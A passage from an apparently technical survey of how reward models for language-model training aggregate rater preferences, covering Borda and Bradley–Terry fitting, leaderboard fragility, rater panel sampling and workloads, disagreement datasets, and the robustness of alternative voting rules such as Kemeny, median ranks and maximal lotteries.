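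The constructions need more responses as the model grows. For polynomials of degree d, they use d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. For the networks, they use 27 responses at width 2 and about 1.5 million at width 100. Each construction starts with a model class and then arranges the responses so that the model has no flexibility left over. A network that can give the responses on a slate any combination of scores behaves as though the scores were free. The theorems are therefore weak evidence about large reward models on short slates. They are more relevant to a whole training set, where one network may have to score hundreds of thousands of responses together.

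The data matter as much as the model. In the example, the comparison between P′ and P has little influence because their features are so close. Rescaling every feature difference to length one puts P′ back above P. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit always respects unanimity if all the differences have equal length and their directions cover the feature space evenly. Covering the space evenly isn't enough without equal lengths. Real data are far from meeting this condition, because embeddings have thousands of dimensions and a language model's responses won't spread evenly over them.

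Even then, the fitted model can contradict a majority order, so the paper's current text does not support the broader result that Dong and colleagues attribute to it.

### Finer and coarser representations

A representation can also be too coarse to separate responses that raters distinguish. Dong and colleagues call the resulting loss the embedding loss. They call the rest of a reward model's avoidable loss the agreement cost, which arises because no single set of scores fits the pooled preferences.

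Agreement cost and embedding loss both appear in a cycle of three responses, where each response beats the next in two thirds of comparisons. Equal scores fit these comparisons best, whether the representation keeps the three responses apart or merges two of them. The avoidable loss is also the same in both cases, at 0.057 per comparison in the units of the Bradley–Terry loss. It is all agreement cost if the responses are kept apart, and all embedding loss if two are merged.

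Dong and colleagues show that, as a representation becomes finer, their lower bound on the first part falls and their lower bound on the second part rises. They call this a tradeoff, and report that total avoidable loss on three preference datasets was often lowest at an intermediate size. But the best possible fit can't get worse when a representation only adds detail, because the model could still compute the score without using that detail. The measured optimum must therefore come from limited data or limits on the fitting.

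The result is therefore more relevant to changed labels than it appears from the theorem alone. A coarse representation pools the labels of similar responses, so many correct labels outweigh one mistake, whereas with a fine representation a score can depend on very few labels. But pooling also means that a mistaken label on one response changes the scores of the others it is merged with.

### Dropping votes from a leaderboard

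The clearest measurements come from leaderboards that rank language models. Chatbot Arena, for example, shows users two models' answers to their prompt, collects their votes and fits one Bradley–Terry score per model. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes whose removal would change the top model. They estimated how much each vote changes the gap between two models' scores, dropped the most influential votes and refitted the scores.

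| Dataset | Judges | Votes dropped | Total votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | people | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | language model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | people | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

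The researchers refitted the scores after each removal, so the changes of leader are certain. Removing even fewer votes may be enough to change the leader, because the search is approximate.

In both votes dropped from the Chatbot Arena human data, a leading model lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have unusual influence. When a model with a fitted 95% chance of winning loses, its total falls 0.95 wins below the expected number, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal.

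Even so, two votes can only reverse a tiny lead. Suppose the model took part in 5,000 comparisons, and an increase of 1 in its score would add about 1,000 expected wins. Removing two upsets then raises its score by about 0.002. A model with a lead that small has a 50.05% chance of winning a direct comparison. The result is strong evidence that first place on this leaderboard meant very little, but not that two votes could reverse a difference users would notice.

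Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. But it also has only six models, which are less likely to include two that are almost equal than a larger group would be, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

They also cite a test in which Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with coin flips, rather than removing chosen votes. This moved two models by up to five ranks.

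The 0.003% share for a leaderboard doesn't carry over to a reward model. A leaderboard gives each language model a separate score based on hundreds or thousands of votes, whereas a reward model scores individual responses, many of which appear in just one comparison. A reward model also ranks responses separately for each prompt, so it has no single first place. It may be more fragile on a prompt with few labels and less fragile where similar prompts supply many more.

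### Nearly unanimous comparisons

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) explains why fitted probabilities are especially unstable when they depend on nearly unanimous comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that X beats Y are the odds that X beats Z times the odds that Z beats Y. If nobody compares X with Y directly, the prediction for that pair depends entirely on the comparisons with Z.

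Suppose 100 raters compare X with a poor response Z, and 99 prefer X. Another 100 compare Y with Z, and 98 prefer Y. The odds for X over Y are then 99 × 2/98, or about 2 to 1, so the model predicts that X wins 67% of the time. If one more rater had preferred Z to X, the prediction would be 50%. If the single dissenter had preferred X, the gap between X and Z would grow without limit and the prediction would approach 100%, so changing two of the 200 labels can move the prediction from 50% to nearly 100%.

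Write p for the chance that X beats Z and q for the chance that Z beats Y. The predicted chance that X beats Y changes with p at a rate of

q(1 − q) / (p + q − 2pq − 1)².

At p = 0.99 and q = 0.02, a small error in p causes an error about 22 times as large in the prediction. The paper gives the example of two models that learn probabilities of 98.01% and 99.99% for the same pair. It reports their predictions for X over Y as 50% and 96%, but its formula gives 99.5% for the second.

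The underlying problem is that when X beats Z in 99 of 100 comparisons, Z is clearly much worse, but the one dissenting vote is poor evidence of how much worse. The standard error of the score gap estimated from those 100 labels is about 1.0, compared with 0.2 for an even split. Comparing X with Y directly would show which is better with far fewer labels than adding more comparisons with Z.

Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that fitting rankings of three or more responses would reduce the sensitivity, but their argument concerns the probability of a whole ranking. The Plackett–Luce model gives any two responses the same odds as a Bradley–Terry model with the same scores, so its predictions for a pair depend on the other pairs in exactly the same way. Longer rankings can still help by supplying the missing comparison between X and Y.

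### Changed label shares in a language model

In the same paper, Xu and Kankanhalli tested the idea by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on made-up preferences among dogs, cats and birds. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. In every dataset, the first animal beat the second in 99% of their comparisons. The second beat the third in a share of comparisons that varied across datasets from 0 to 100%, in steps of 5 percentage points. No sample compared the first with the third.

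Each version was trained three times and then asked 200 times which animal it preferred. Comparatively small changes in the data moved the model from almost never choosing the first animal over the third to almost always choosing it.

The formula predicts such a swing. If the second animal never beats the third, the first should never beat the third either. If the second beats the third 5% of the time, the first should beat the third 84% of the time. But some of the large swings in the experiment came at shares where the formula predicts little sensitivity, and the paper suggests biases in the model or difficulties in training as possible causes. The experiment is good evidence that a modest change in labels can reverse a preference that does not appear in the data. It is weaker evidence that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts when this happens, and comparisons among three animals are very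 different from ordinary prompts.

When scores are free and every pair has equally many labels, purely random label errors don't change the order, given enough data. If each label flips independently with probability ε, a win rate of p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)p on average, so all the gaps in average win rate shrink by the same factor, 1 − 2ε. In Example 1, flipping 20% of labels reduces B's average win rate from 80% to 68% and A's from 60% to 56%.

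The number of labels must grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², or about 2.8 here, to compensate. Under the Hoeffding bound, 99% confidence that B finishes ahead of A now requires 143 labels per pair instead of 52. This guarantee does not extend to a network with shared parameters, where the order may not follow the Borda scores even without errors. Deliberately corrupted labels can do more damage than the same number of random flips, because they can target the most influential comparisons and all shift the result in the same direction.

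### From a small score gap to a large change in behaviour

A few labels can have a large effect in the end because idealised policy training multiplies each response's probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr). This factor comes from the penalty for drift. If π₀ and π are the response probabilities before and after training, the objective is the average reward minus 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π₀, a measure of how far apart they are. (Many papers write β for the weight of this penalty, which is 1/β here.) Let

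π*(x) = π₀(x) · e^(βr(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training objective then equals

(log Z − KL divergence of π from π*) / β.

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π*. The new odds of X against Y are therefore the old odds times e^(β(r(X) − r(Y))).

If X and Y, the two responses compared only with Z, each beat Z 98 times out of 100, they have equal scores and training leaves their relative odds unchanged. Changing one of the 200 labels so that X wins 99 times puts X's score ahead of Y's by log(99/49), or 0.70. With β = 10, training then multiplies the odds of X against Y by about 1,100. If the language model wrote the two equally often before training, it now writes X about 99.9% of the time that it writes either.

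The policy can also move towards responses outside the slate. In the example with P and P′, a response one mark worse than P on both helpfulness and harmlessness would score 0.12 higher than P. Training with β = 10 would multiply its probability relative to P by 3.3, even though every rater would prefer P.

Real training usually stops short of this ideal optimum, which limits the damage. A smaller β also limits it, but less is then learned from the correct gaps, because β magnifies correct and incorrect gaps alike. With β = 10, an error of 0.07 in a score gap can double or halve the odds between two responses. A reward model that learned the gap only from direct comparisons of one evenly matched pair would need more than 800 labels to reduce the standard error to 0.07. Developers rarely collect more than a few labels per pair, so they depend on the network to combine evidence from similar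 prompts correctly.

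## What follows from training on a fixed group of raters?

A reward model trained on a fixed group of raters learns that group's preferences, weighted toward the raters who label more. Extra labels from the same raters improve its estimate of their preferences, but not of other people's.

### The panel as the whole group or as a sample

Suppose a firm trains a model to draft its contracts, and its twelve partners have the final say on what a good draft looks like. If all twelve rate the drafts, the only errors are mistakes in their labels. With more labels, these mistakes average out and the fitted order approaches the partners' Borda order. The characterisations of Borda for a fixed set of raters suit this case because they don't refer to anyone other than the raters.

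Most developers hire raters to represent a much larger group, such as the users of a chatbot. For this case, Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the probability that a random member of the population prefers it to another response chosen at random. A panel of raters can only estimate that probability, and the estimate depends on who is on the panel.

Suppose 60% of a population prefer A to B, 40% prefer B to A, and each label matches the rater's real preference 80% of the time. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the share of labels that favour A.

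| Raters | Labels per rater | Error about the panel | Error about the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 6.3 | 7.8 |
| 40 | 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 40 | unlimited | 0 | 4.6 |
| 400 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

If only the panel's views count, 400 labels are worth the same whether they come from 40 people or 400. As a measure of the population, the labels from 40 people leave twice the error, and no amount of extra work by those 40 brings it below 4.6 points. (The error is smaller if the panel makes up much of the population. Forty of a firm's 50 employees would leave less than half of it.)

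### How many raters does a slate need?

On a slate of four, dividing each rater's Borda points by three puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average over n randomly drawn raters misses the population average by t or more, in either direction, with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). For all four responses together the limit is 8 · exp(−2nt²). Setting this to 5% gives

t = √(log 160 / (2n)).

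| Raters who all rank the slate | Margin on each average score |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.50 |
| 40 | ±0.25 |
| 254 | ±0.10 |
| 1,015 | ±0.05 |

If opinions in the population split as in Example 1, the true averages are 0.80 for B, 0.60 for A, 0.47 for C and 0.13 for D. A margin of ±0.25 is too wide to separate B from A, but 254 raters are just enough to separate them. Applying the inequality directly to B's lead over each rival reduces the number of raters needed to about 150.

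Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, so the actual risk is often lower. In this population, B wins whenever more than a quarter of the panel rank B, C, D, A. A random panel of 40 meets that condition 96% of the time, but a panel of five only 66%. A developer who hired five other people from the same population would train towards A about one time in three.

These figures apply only if the raters are a random sample. A panel recruited through one English-language job site represents, at best, the people who use that site, however many raters it includes.

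### One rater per prompt

In practice, a whole panel of raters rarely ranks the same set of items. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) compares two widely used public datasets in which each prompt had only one rater. Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data have 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, and PRISM, which was built to cover diverse raters, has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 raters.

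When a single rater labels each prompt, training can reflect the panel's Borda order only by pooling labels across similar prompts. The pooled labels represent the whole panel only if the developer assigns prompts to raters at random.

Pooling can't recover a group preference that is specific to one unusual prompt. It also can't show why raters disagree. If one rater picks the longer answer to a question about tax and another picks the shorter answer to a similar question, the raters may have different tastes, or the questions may call for different answers. If one rater labelled all the medical prompts, the model learns that rater's taste in medical answers, and there are no other labels to show whether that taste is unusual.

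Pooling also doesn't make up for a small panel, because correlated labels average out poorly, just as shared errors do. If each of n raters gives k labels with correlation ρ, they are worth

nk / (1 + (k − 1) · ρ)

labels from different people. In the example with 80% accurate labels, ρ is 0.35 if every prompt raises the same choice between A and B. Forty raters who give 250 labels each then produce 10,000 labels that are worth 113 labels from 113 people. Further labels can raise that only to 114. Real prompts vary, so ρ is probably lower for most of them, but it could be high for a persistent taste such as a liking for short answers.

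### Unequal workloads

The training loss sums over labels, without weighting raters equally. The rater's identity is part of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, so if raters label a similar mix of pairs, a rater who supplies 10% of the labels gets 10% of the weight.

Suppose twelve raters rank A, B, C, D and one ranks B, C, D, A. With equal workloads, A beats B by 36 points to 27. If the thirteenth rater labels five times as many similar slates as each of the others, B wins by 39 to 36, even though that rater supplied only 29% of the labels. A minority of the labels is enough because each ranking that puts A last gives B a three-point lead over A, while each of the other rankings gives A a lead of only one point.

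The sampling margin also widens when raters have unequal workloads. If w is each rater's share of the labels, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin as it would for 1/Σw² raters with equal workloads. When one of 40 raters supplies half the labels and the others share the rest equally, this effective number of raters is 3.9, and the margin is ±0.81 instead of the ±0.25 for equal workloads.

A developer can restore equal votes by dividing the loss on each label by the number of labels its rater gave. This makes sense when raters have different tastes. If they share the same taste and differ only through mistakes, it wastes information, because it gives the most weight to labels from raters who gave very few.

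Reweighting also requires knowing who gave each label. PRISM records this, and its raters gave a median of 19 comparisons and a mean of 18, so there is no obvious sign that a few people dominate. In Anthropic's data the mean is about 1,470 per rater, but the public version doesn't identify raters, so outsiders can't check or correct the distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to steer the model, and a rater with a large share of the labels would gain more by doing so.

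### Who are the raters?

In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model tuned with RLHF, on labels from about 40 contractors. The company also tested reward models on contractors whose labels it had left out of training, and the models predicted their choices only slightly less accurately than those of contractors in the training data.

That result suggests that a reward model can carry over from one contractor to another. It doesn't cover people OpenAI wouldn't have hired. An average over all comparisons can also hide a sharp disagreement on a few. If a model predicts 70% of choices correctly and a new group has the opposite preference on one comparison in twenty, its accuracy falls by only two percentage points.

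Zhang, Milli and colleagues looked for differences in a far broader sample. The polling firm YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and picked one of four responses to each. For most prompts, the researchers had chosen responses that contrasted secular with traditional values, or self-expression with economic and physical security.

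In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four combinations of values. A panel from one country can therefore contain much of the disagreement, and a panel with quotas for five countries can still miss it if it attracts only one kind of person within each country. The survey doesn't measure how often people disagree about ordinary responses, because the researchers chose responses to bring out differences in values.

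Even a representative panel can only choose among the responses it is shown, and ordinary sets of responses may give raters little chance to express those differences. When the researchers sampled four responses at a time from each of 21 language models, on average only 15% of the sets included a response with traditional values and 30% included one that emphasised security. Asking a model for four responses with diverse values raised these shares to 60% and 53%.

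### How far do raters agree?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged the same pair of responses. It counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every preference was slight or a tie. Weighted kappa measures how much raters agree, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

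| Dataset | Pairs | Raters per pair | Diverging pairs | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,000 | 4 | 39% | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 | 12,000 | 3 to 5 | 24% | 0.39 |

MultiPref's raters compared the two responses directly, while HelpSteer2's raters scored each response from 1 to 5 and the researchers took the difference. This difference in method may explain some of the gap between the datasets. The strongest disagreements, in which each response had a rater who found it significantly better, made up 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

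The researchers then read samples of diverging pairs and assigned causes, often several to one pair. Length was a cause in 38% of MultiPref's cases and 44% of HelpSteer2's, formatting in 20% and 32%, an ambiguous prompt in 20% and 22%, and errors in the response in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not careless labelling.

These causes are plausible, but they come from reading the responses, and the three researchers who coded them agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Asking the same raters the same questions again would be a better test. A rater who prefers short answers should choose the short one again, while a rater who chose it by mistake often won't.

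Developers sometimes remove disagreement among raters from a dataset before others can study it. The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out samples on which raters disagreed strongly, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to get the individual labels from its creators.

A reward model's confidence is also a poor guide to agreement among raters. The researchers trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. The models preferred one response about as strongly on diverging pairs as on pairs where raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's label. This is partly expected under Borda-type aggregation, because the gap between two responses also depends on how each compares with the other responses.

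Three to five raters per pair are too few to estimate a population's preference on one prompt. Zhang, Milli and colleagues therefore released the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the five countries they surveyed. In it, 2,582 prompts have at least ten raters each. Ten raters are enough to find prompts on which people clearly differ, but they estimate the average Borda scores on a slate of four responses only to within ±0.50.

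Raters in Community Alignment also choose one favourite out of four responses and leave the rest unranked. If a developer turns each choice into three pairs, with the favourite beating each of the others, Bradley–Terry training no longer ranks responses as Borda does. The fitted odds that x beats y equal the number of raters who chose x divided by the number who chose y, which is exactly the ratio of wins in the data for every pair. The model therefore ranks responses by their number of first choices, as plurality does, and would put A first in Example 1.

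### What can't pooled comparisons reveal about types of rater?

Suppose half of a population rank A, B, C and the other half rank C, B, A. In a second population, half rank B, A, C and half rank C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so a developer who asks each rater for one comparison gets the same data from both. But the favorites are A and C in the first population and B and C in the second, so a developer who wanted to offer two versions of a model would need to know which population it was serving.

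Disagreement between raters may reflect lasting differences between them, or it may come from raters who had no clear preference and chose at random because the form forced them to choose. Both would produce the same data. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies this ambiguity.

A second comparison from the same rater distinguishes all three cases. If each rater compares A with B and then B with C, B always wins exactly one comparison in the first population, and wins both or neither in the second. If raters choose at random, each of these two outcomes happens half the time. With three responses, two comparisons per rater, spread over all the pairs, are enough to work out the share of raters with each of the six rankings. They are not enough with four responses, because there are 24 possible rankings but the data provide at most 21 independent numbers.

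For larger sets of responses, the developer needs an assumption about how preferences on different responses are related. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assume that each rater's reward is linear in a response's features, with personal weights θ. They scale every rater's weights to length one, so that all raters' preferences are equally strong overall. A comparison between two responses then depends only on the direction q in which their features differ, and the rater prefers the first response if θ · q is positive.

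With one comparison per rater, the developer can recover the average weights. If q is a random direction and Q(q) is the share of raters who prefer the response on that side, then

average of θ = (1/c) · average of Q(q) · q,

where c depends only on the number of features and is 1/π for two. The formula works because the directions a rater says yes to are spread symmetrically around that rater's own θ, so their average points the same way. The average weights give the average value of any response, and so identify the response with the highest average.

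One comparison can't show how far raters differ. If half the raters have weights θ and the other half have exactly the opposite weights, every comparison splits evenly, whatever θ is. Two comparisons per rater solve this. Let Q(q, q′) be the share who say yes to both. Then

average of θᵢθⱼ = (1/c²) · average of Q(q, q′) · qᵢ · q′ⱼ,

which gives the spread of the weights and how they vary together. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons identify the entire distribution. Single comparisons already determine the averages of all products with an odd number of weights. Any product with an even number can be split into two odd ones, whose joint average comes from the pair of answers. One graded answer per rater, which records only whether the preference exceeds some fixed strength, is also enough for almost any choice of that strength.

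Different assumptions explain why these results seem to contradict *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), which reports that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Without limits on how strongly people feel, a 60% majority for A may consist of people who barely care, and no number of votes between A and B will reveal this. In the model of Ge and colleagues, a rater who cares little about one feature must care more about another, so comparisons in other directions supply the missing information. They also assume that the developer can produce two responses that differ in any direction, which is a strong assumption when embeddings have thousands of dimensions. The theorem therefore sets an upper limit on what two answers could reveal, and real data will reveal less.

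*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) repeats a stronger claim, that identifying types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses. An and Du describe a related argument more cautiously, saying it shows that comparisons alone can be insufficient without extra structure. A ranking of three responses helps because it links three comparisons to one person. But the calculation for three responses and the theorem of Ge and colleagues both show that two comparisons from the same person can be enough.

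The easiest improvement for many developers is therefore to store a rater ID with each label. The median rater in Community Alignment gave 67 comparisons, far more than two. The IDs matter for checking workloads, measuring how divided the raters are, or training different models for different groups, but not for computing Borda scores.

### Replacing or adding raters

When raters rank m responses, replacing one rater changes the gap between two responses' Borda scores by at most 2(m − 1) points. In Example 1 this maximum is six points, twice B's lead over A. Replacing a rater who put A last with one who ranks the responses A, B, C, D makes A win.

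In a panel of 500 with the same proportions, B leads A by 300 points, so a tie requires replacing at least 50 raters. Fifty are enough only if they all ranked B first and A last and their replacements do the opposite. Adding a rater changes a gap by at most m − 1 points, so a tie would require at least 100 new raters. Ordinary turnover is much less dangerous if the newcomers come from the same population as the people they replace.

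It is different if opinions have shifted. Suppose the share of people who rank B, C, D, A falls from 40% to 10%, and everyone else ranks A, B, C, D. A new panel on its own would choose A. But a developer who adds the new labels to the old ones continues to get B until the new labels outnumber the old, because only then does the share of B, C, D, A rankings in the pooled data fall below a quarter. With 100,000 old labels, that means collecting more than 100,000 new ones or giving the old ones less weight. (If the old and new panels have the same Borda winner, reinforcement guarantees that the combined panel has it too.)

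### Updating a jury of raters

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to keep up with such changes using fewer resources. The developer first trains a small set of basic reward functions on a large dataset that records which rater gave each label. Each rater's reward model is then a weighted sum of these functions. When the language model has to respond, a jury of these personal reward models ranks several candidate responses, and a voting rule such as Borda picks one. Each juror has one vote, so raters who labelled more data don't have more influence.

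To update the jury, the developer asks new people a few questions and fits only their weights, leaving the basic functions unchanged. Earlier work that Freedman cites found that as few as ten comparisons can be enough for one person.

The demonstration uses simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-chosen weights on six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. Freedman drew 200 juries of 30 for each century, and another 200 with equal numbers of raters from all three. The table shows how often the juries chose the most common Borda winner.

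| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 100% | 97% | 55% | 66% |
| Marriage | 95% | 85% | 94% | 70% |
| Witchcraft | 99% | 79% | 98% | 93% |

The raters and questions are artificial, but the numbers show how much the outcome can depend on which raters are drawn for the panel. They also show that agreement among raters doesn't guarantee a stable outcome. On gender equality, the rankings of 20th-century jurors had an average correlation of only 0.08, yet 97% of their juries chose the same response. The 21st-century jurors' rankings had an average correlation of 0.50, but their juries split almost evenly. Jurors can agree about most of the slate and still be nearly tied on the top two responses.

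Freedman also proposes a sliding window, which keeps only the jurors recruited in the last ω periods. The paper measures how far the jury is from the current population by the smallest average distance that one set of weights would have to move to match the other, after scaling each person's weights to length one. If the population moves by at most δ per period, this distance is at most

error in fitting the jurors' weights + error from sampling jurors + (ω − 1) · δ/2.

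A longer window reduces sampling error by providing a larger jury, but it also includes older views. With δ = 0.05, these older views add at most 0.10 to the error for a window of five periods and nothing for a window of one.

The sampling error in this bound shrinks slowly as the jury grows. With six basic functions, halving it takes roughly 32 times as many jurors, compared with four times as many to halve the Hoeffding margin on a Borda score. More jurors are needed because the bound covers the whole distribution of values, while a Borda score is a single average. A developer who only wants the Borda winner can use a smaller jury than this bound requires. But a small distance doesn't guarantee the right winner, because a slight change in weights can reverse a juror's ranking of two close responses.

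The larger risk is that the basic functions stay fixed. If they capture only length and formality, and new raters care whether an answer cites its sources, no choice of weights can express that. The bound doesn't include this error, because it defines each person's values as the best approximation that the basic functions allow. The demonstration avoids the problem by using the same six concerns to create the raters and to model them. A developer could test whether the updated reward models predict new raters' choices as well as they predicted the original raters', and retrain the basic functions if they don't.

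## Would another aggregation rule be more robust?

No rule is more robust than the Borda count to every kind of change. Rules based on majorities or median ranks resist a hostile minority better when the other raters agree, but their results can change abruptly when a majority is narrow. Maximal lotteries, which calculate a probability for each response and choose one at random, are unaffected by exact duplicates. If raters want different things, training separate models may help more than changing the rule.

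### The alternatives on Example 1

Several rules choose the ranking closest to the raters' rankings and differ only in how they measure distance. Kemeny's rule counts the pairs of responses that two rankings order differently. Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues note in *Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (2023) that measuring distance by the sum of squared rank differences gives the Borda count. Using absolute differences instead orders responses by median rank, if no two medians are equal. Squaring gives extra weight to a rater who places a response far from where others place it, which is why statisticians often prefer medians when they expect outliers. A trimmed average is a compromise that drops a fixed number of each response's best and worst ranks and averages the rest.

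Training on majority-vote labels gives developers the Copeland rule, which scores each response by how many others it beats in a majority vote. A maximal lottery assigns each response a probability. If one response is drawn using these probabilities and another using any other set, raters prefer the first at least as often as the second, on average. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, and if there is none, the lottery spreads its probability over several responses.

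The table shows the results for Example 1, where three raters rank A, B, C, D and two rank B, C, D, A. In the last column, one of the three switches to B, C, D, A.

| Rule | Example 1 | After one rater switches |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | B, A, C, D | B, C, A, D |
| Average rank, best and worst dropped | B, A, C, D | B, C, A, D |
| Median rank | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A |
| Copeland | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A |
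| Kemeny | A, B, C, D | B, C, D, A |
| Maximal lottery | always A | always B |

One rater moves A from first place to last, even though medians are supposed to limit a single rater's influence. A's ranks are 1, 1, 1, 4 and 4, so changing one of the 1s to a 4 moves the median from 1 to 4. A median is stable when most raters rank a response about the same, but very unstable when they split into two camps of nearly equal size.

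The margin behind Kemeny's choice is also smaller than it looks in the table. The ranking A, B, C, D disagrees with the raters on 6 pairwise judgments, and B, A, C, D disagrees on 7.

In 1958, Duncan Black proposed choosing the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Barberà and Bossert (2025), in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule*, give what they think is the rule's first axiomatic characterisation. The rule chooses A in Example 1, but it can switch to B even if no rater changes their mind about A and B. If one of A's supporters moves C to the top, A still beats B by three to two but now loses to C. There is then no Condorcet winner, so Black's rule chooses B.

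### A few hostile raters

Suppose the honest raters all rank A first and B second, while attackers rank B first and A last. Borda worked out that this is the worst case for a leader. With ten items, B wins the Borda count once attackers make up more than a tenth of the panel. Majority rules and median ranks keep A first until attackers make up half. A trimmed average keeps A first whenever the attackers' share is no larger than the share it drops at each end.

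This is the best case for the alternatives, and it depends on honest raters agreeing. In a panel of 500 with the proportions of Example 1, replacing 50 well-chosen raters is enough to tie A and B under both Borda and pairwise majority. Trimming also doesn't distinguish attackers from sincere dissenters. Ignoring the two raters who put A last is right if they are attackers, but if A insulted them, it discards the most useful labels in the data.

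Goibert and colleagues measure robustness with a breakdown function, the smallest share of the rankings an attacker must change to reverse a given share of the pairs in the result. They compare Kemeny, Borda and the ranking based on absolute differences, and none is the most robust throughout. In their example with four items, changing less than 5% of the rankings could reverse more than half of the pairs in Kemeny's ranking. The evidence about Borda is weaker, because they give upper and lower bounds for Kemeny's breakdown function but only lower bounds for the other two.

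In a large panel with the proportions of Example 1, Borda's ranking changes sooner than Kemeny's but less drastically. Kemeny's ranking doesn't change until an attacker replaces a tenth of the raters. Just above that share, A can lose its majority against B, C and D at once, which reverses half of the six pairs. Under Borda, replacing 8% of the raters is enough for C to draw level with A. But reversing half of the pairs requires changing the order of at least two of B, C and D, on which all the raters agree, and that takes replacing a quarter of the panel.

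Goibert and colleagues propose making a ranking more robust by merging near-ties. Their method starts from a ranking such as Kemeny's and groups neighbouring responses if every pair in the group splits the raters nearly evenly. In their experiments with four items, this made Kemeny's ranking much more robust for most of the distributions they tried, with very little loss of accuracy. They did not test merging on Borda's ranking, although the method would work there too.

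With a tolerance of 60 to 40, merging ties A and B for first in Example 1, ahead of C and D. If just over a tenth of the raters switch to the ranking B, C, D, A, the merged ranking becomes B, then C, then A and D tied, so A falls from a tie for first to a tie for last. Merging can't prevent this, because A is nearly tied with each of the others while B, C and D are far apart. A very wide tolerance would prevent it, but only by declaring everything tied, so the result would no longer rank anything.

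### Random errors

The case for Kemeny's rule is strongest when all the raters are trying to report the same true ranking. Under the Mallows model, Kemeny's ranking then makes the data most probable, because it needs the fewest total swaps to match the raters' rankings. Finding it is NP-hard, so it can be impractical on long slates, whereas Borda only requires adding and sorting. On a slate of four, a computer can check all 24 rankings. Goibert and colleagues cite a guarantee that Borda's ranking disagrees with the raters at most five times as much as Kemeny's.

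The argument is weaker when raters have different tastes. In Example 1 it would imply that three raters made no errors and two made the same error of three swaps. If each rater instead makes errors around a personal ranking, then at φ = 0.5 the errors in Example 1 usually make B the Condorcet winner instead of A. Pairwise majority, Kemeny and maximal lotteries then change their winner, while Borda keeps its own. Median ranks don't help, because in a large panel the errors move A's median from 1 to 2, which ties it with B. In Example 2, the majority rules keep their winner more reliably than Borda does.

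### Duplicate responses

A Condorcet winner remains one when duplicates are added, as long as none of them beats it. Majority rules therefore still choose A in Example 1 when copies of A or B are added below the originals. Under rules based on ranks, duplicates can change the result. One slightly worse copy of A puts A ahead of B under the trimmed average, but only ties them under Borda.

Majority rules differ from each other when there is a cycle. Suppose 4 raters rank A, B, C; 4 rank B, C, A; and 5 rank C, A, B. A developer then adds C′, which every rater puts directly below C.

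| Rule | Without C′ | With C′ |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | C | C |
| Copeland | A, B and C tie | B and C tie |
| Kemeny | C | B |
| Maximal lottery | A 3/13, B 5/13, C 5/13 | the same |

Kemeny's result is the most surprising, because adding C′, a worse version of C, makes C lose. Ranking C first means overruling the majority that prefers B to C. Adding C′ doubles the penalty for this, since the same majority also prefers B to C′. Overruling the majority that prefers A to B then carries the smaller penalty.

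Maximal lotteries have the best record here, but Halpern and colleagues point out that adding a near-duplicate can still change the result, however close the copy is to the original. Suppose 50.1% of raters prefer A to B, so the lottery always chooses A. If we add a reworded B that ties with the original, and 50.1% prefer it to A, the lottery never chooses A. For near-duplicates in generated text, weighting each response by how many similar responses there are is a more direct remedy than changing the rule.

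### How much average welfare can a rule lose?

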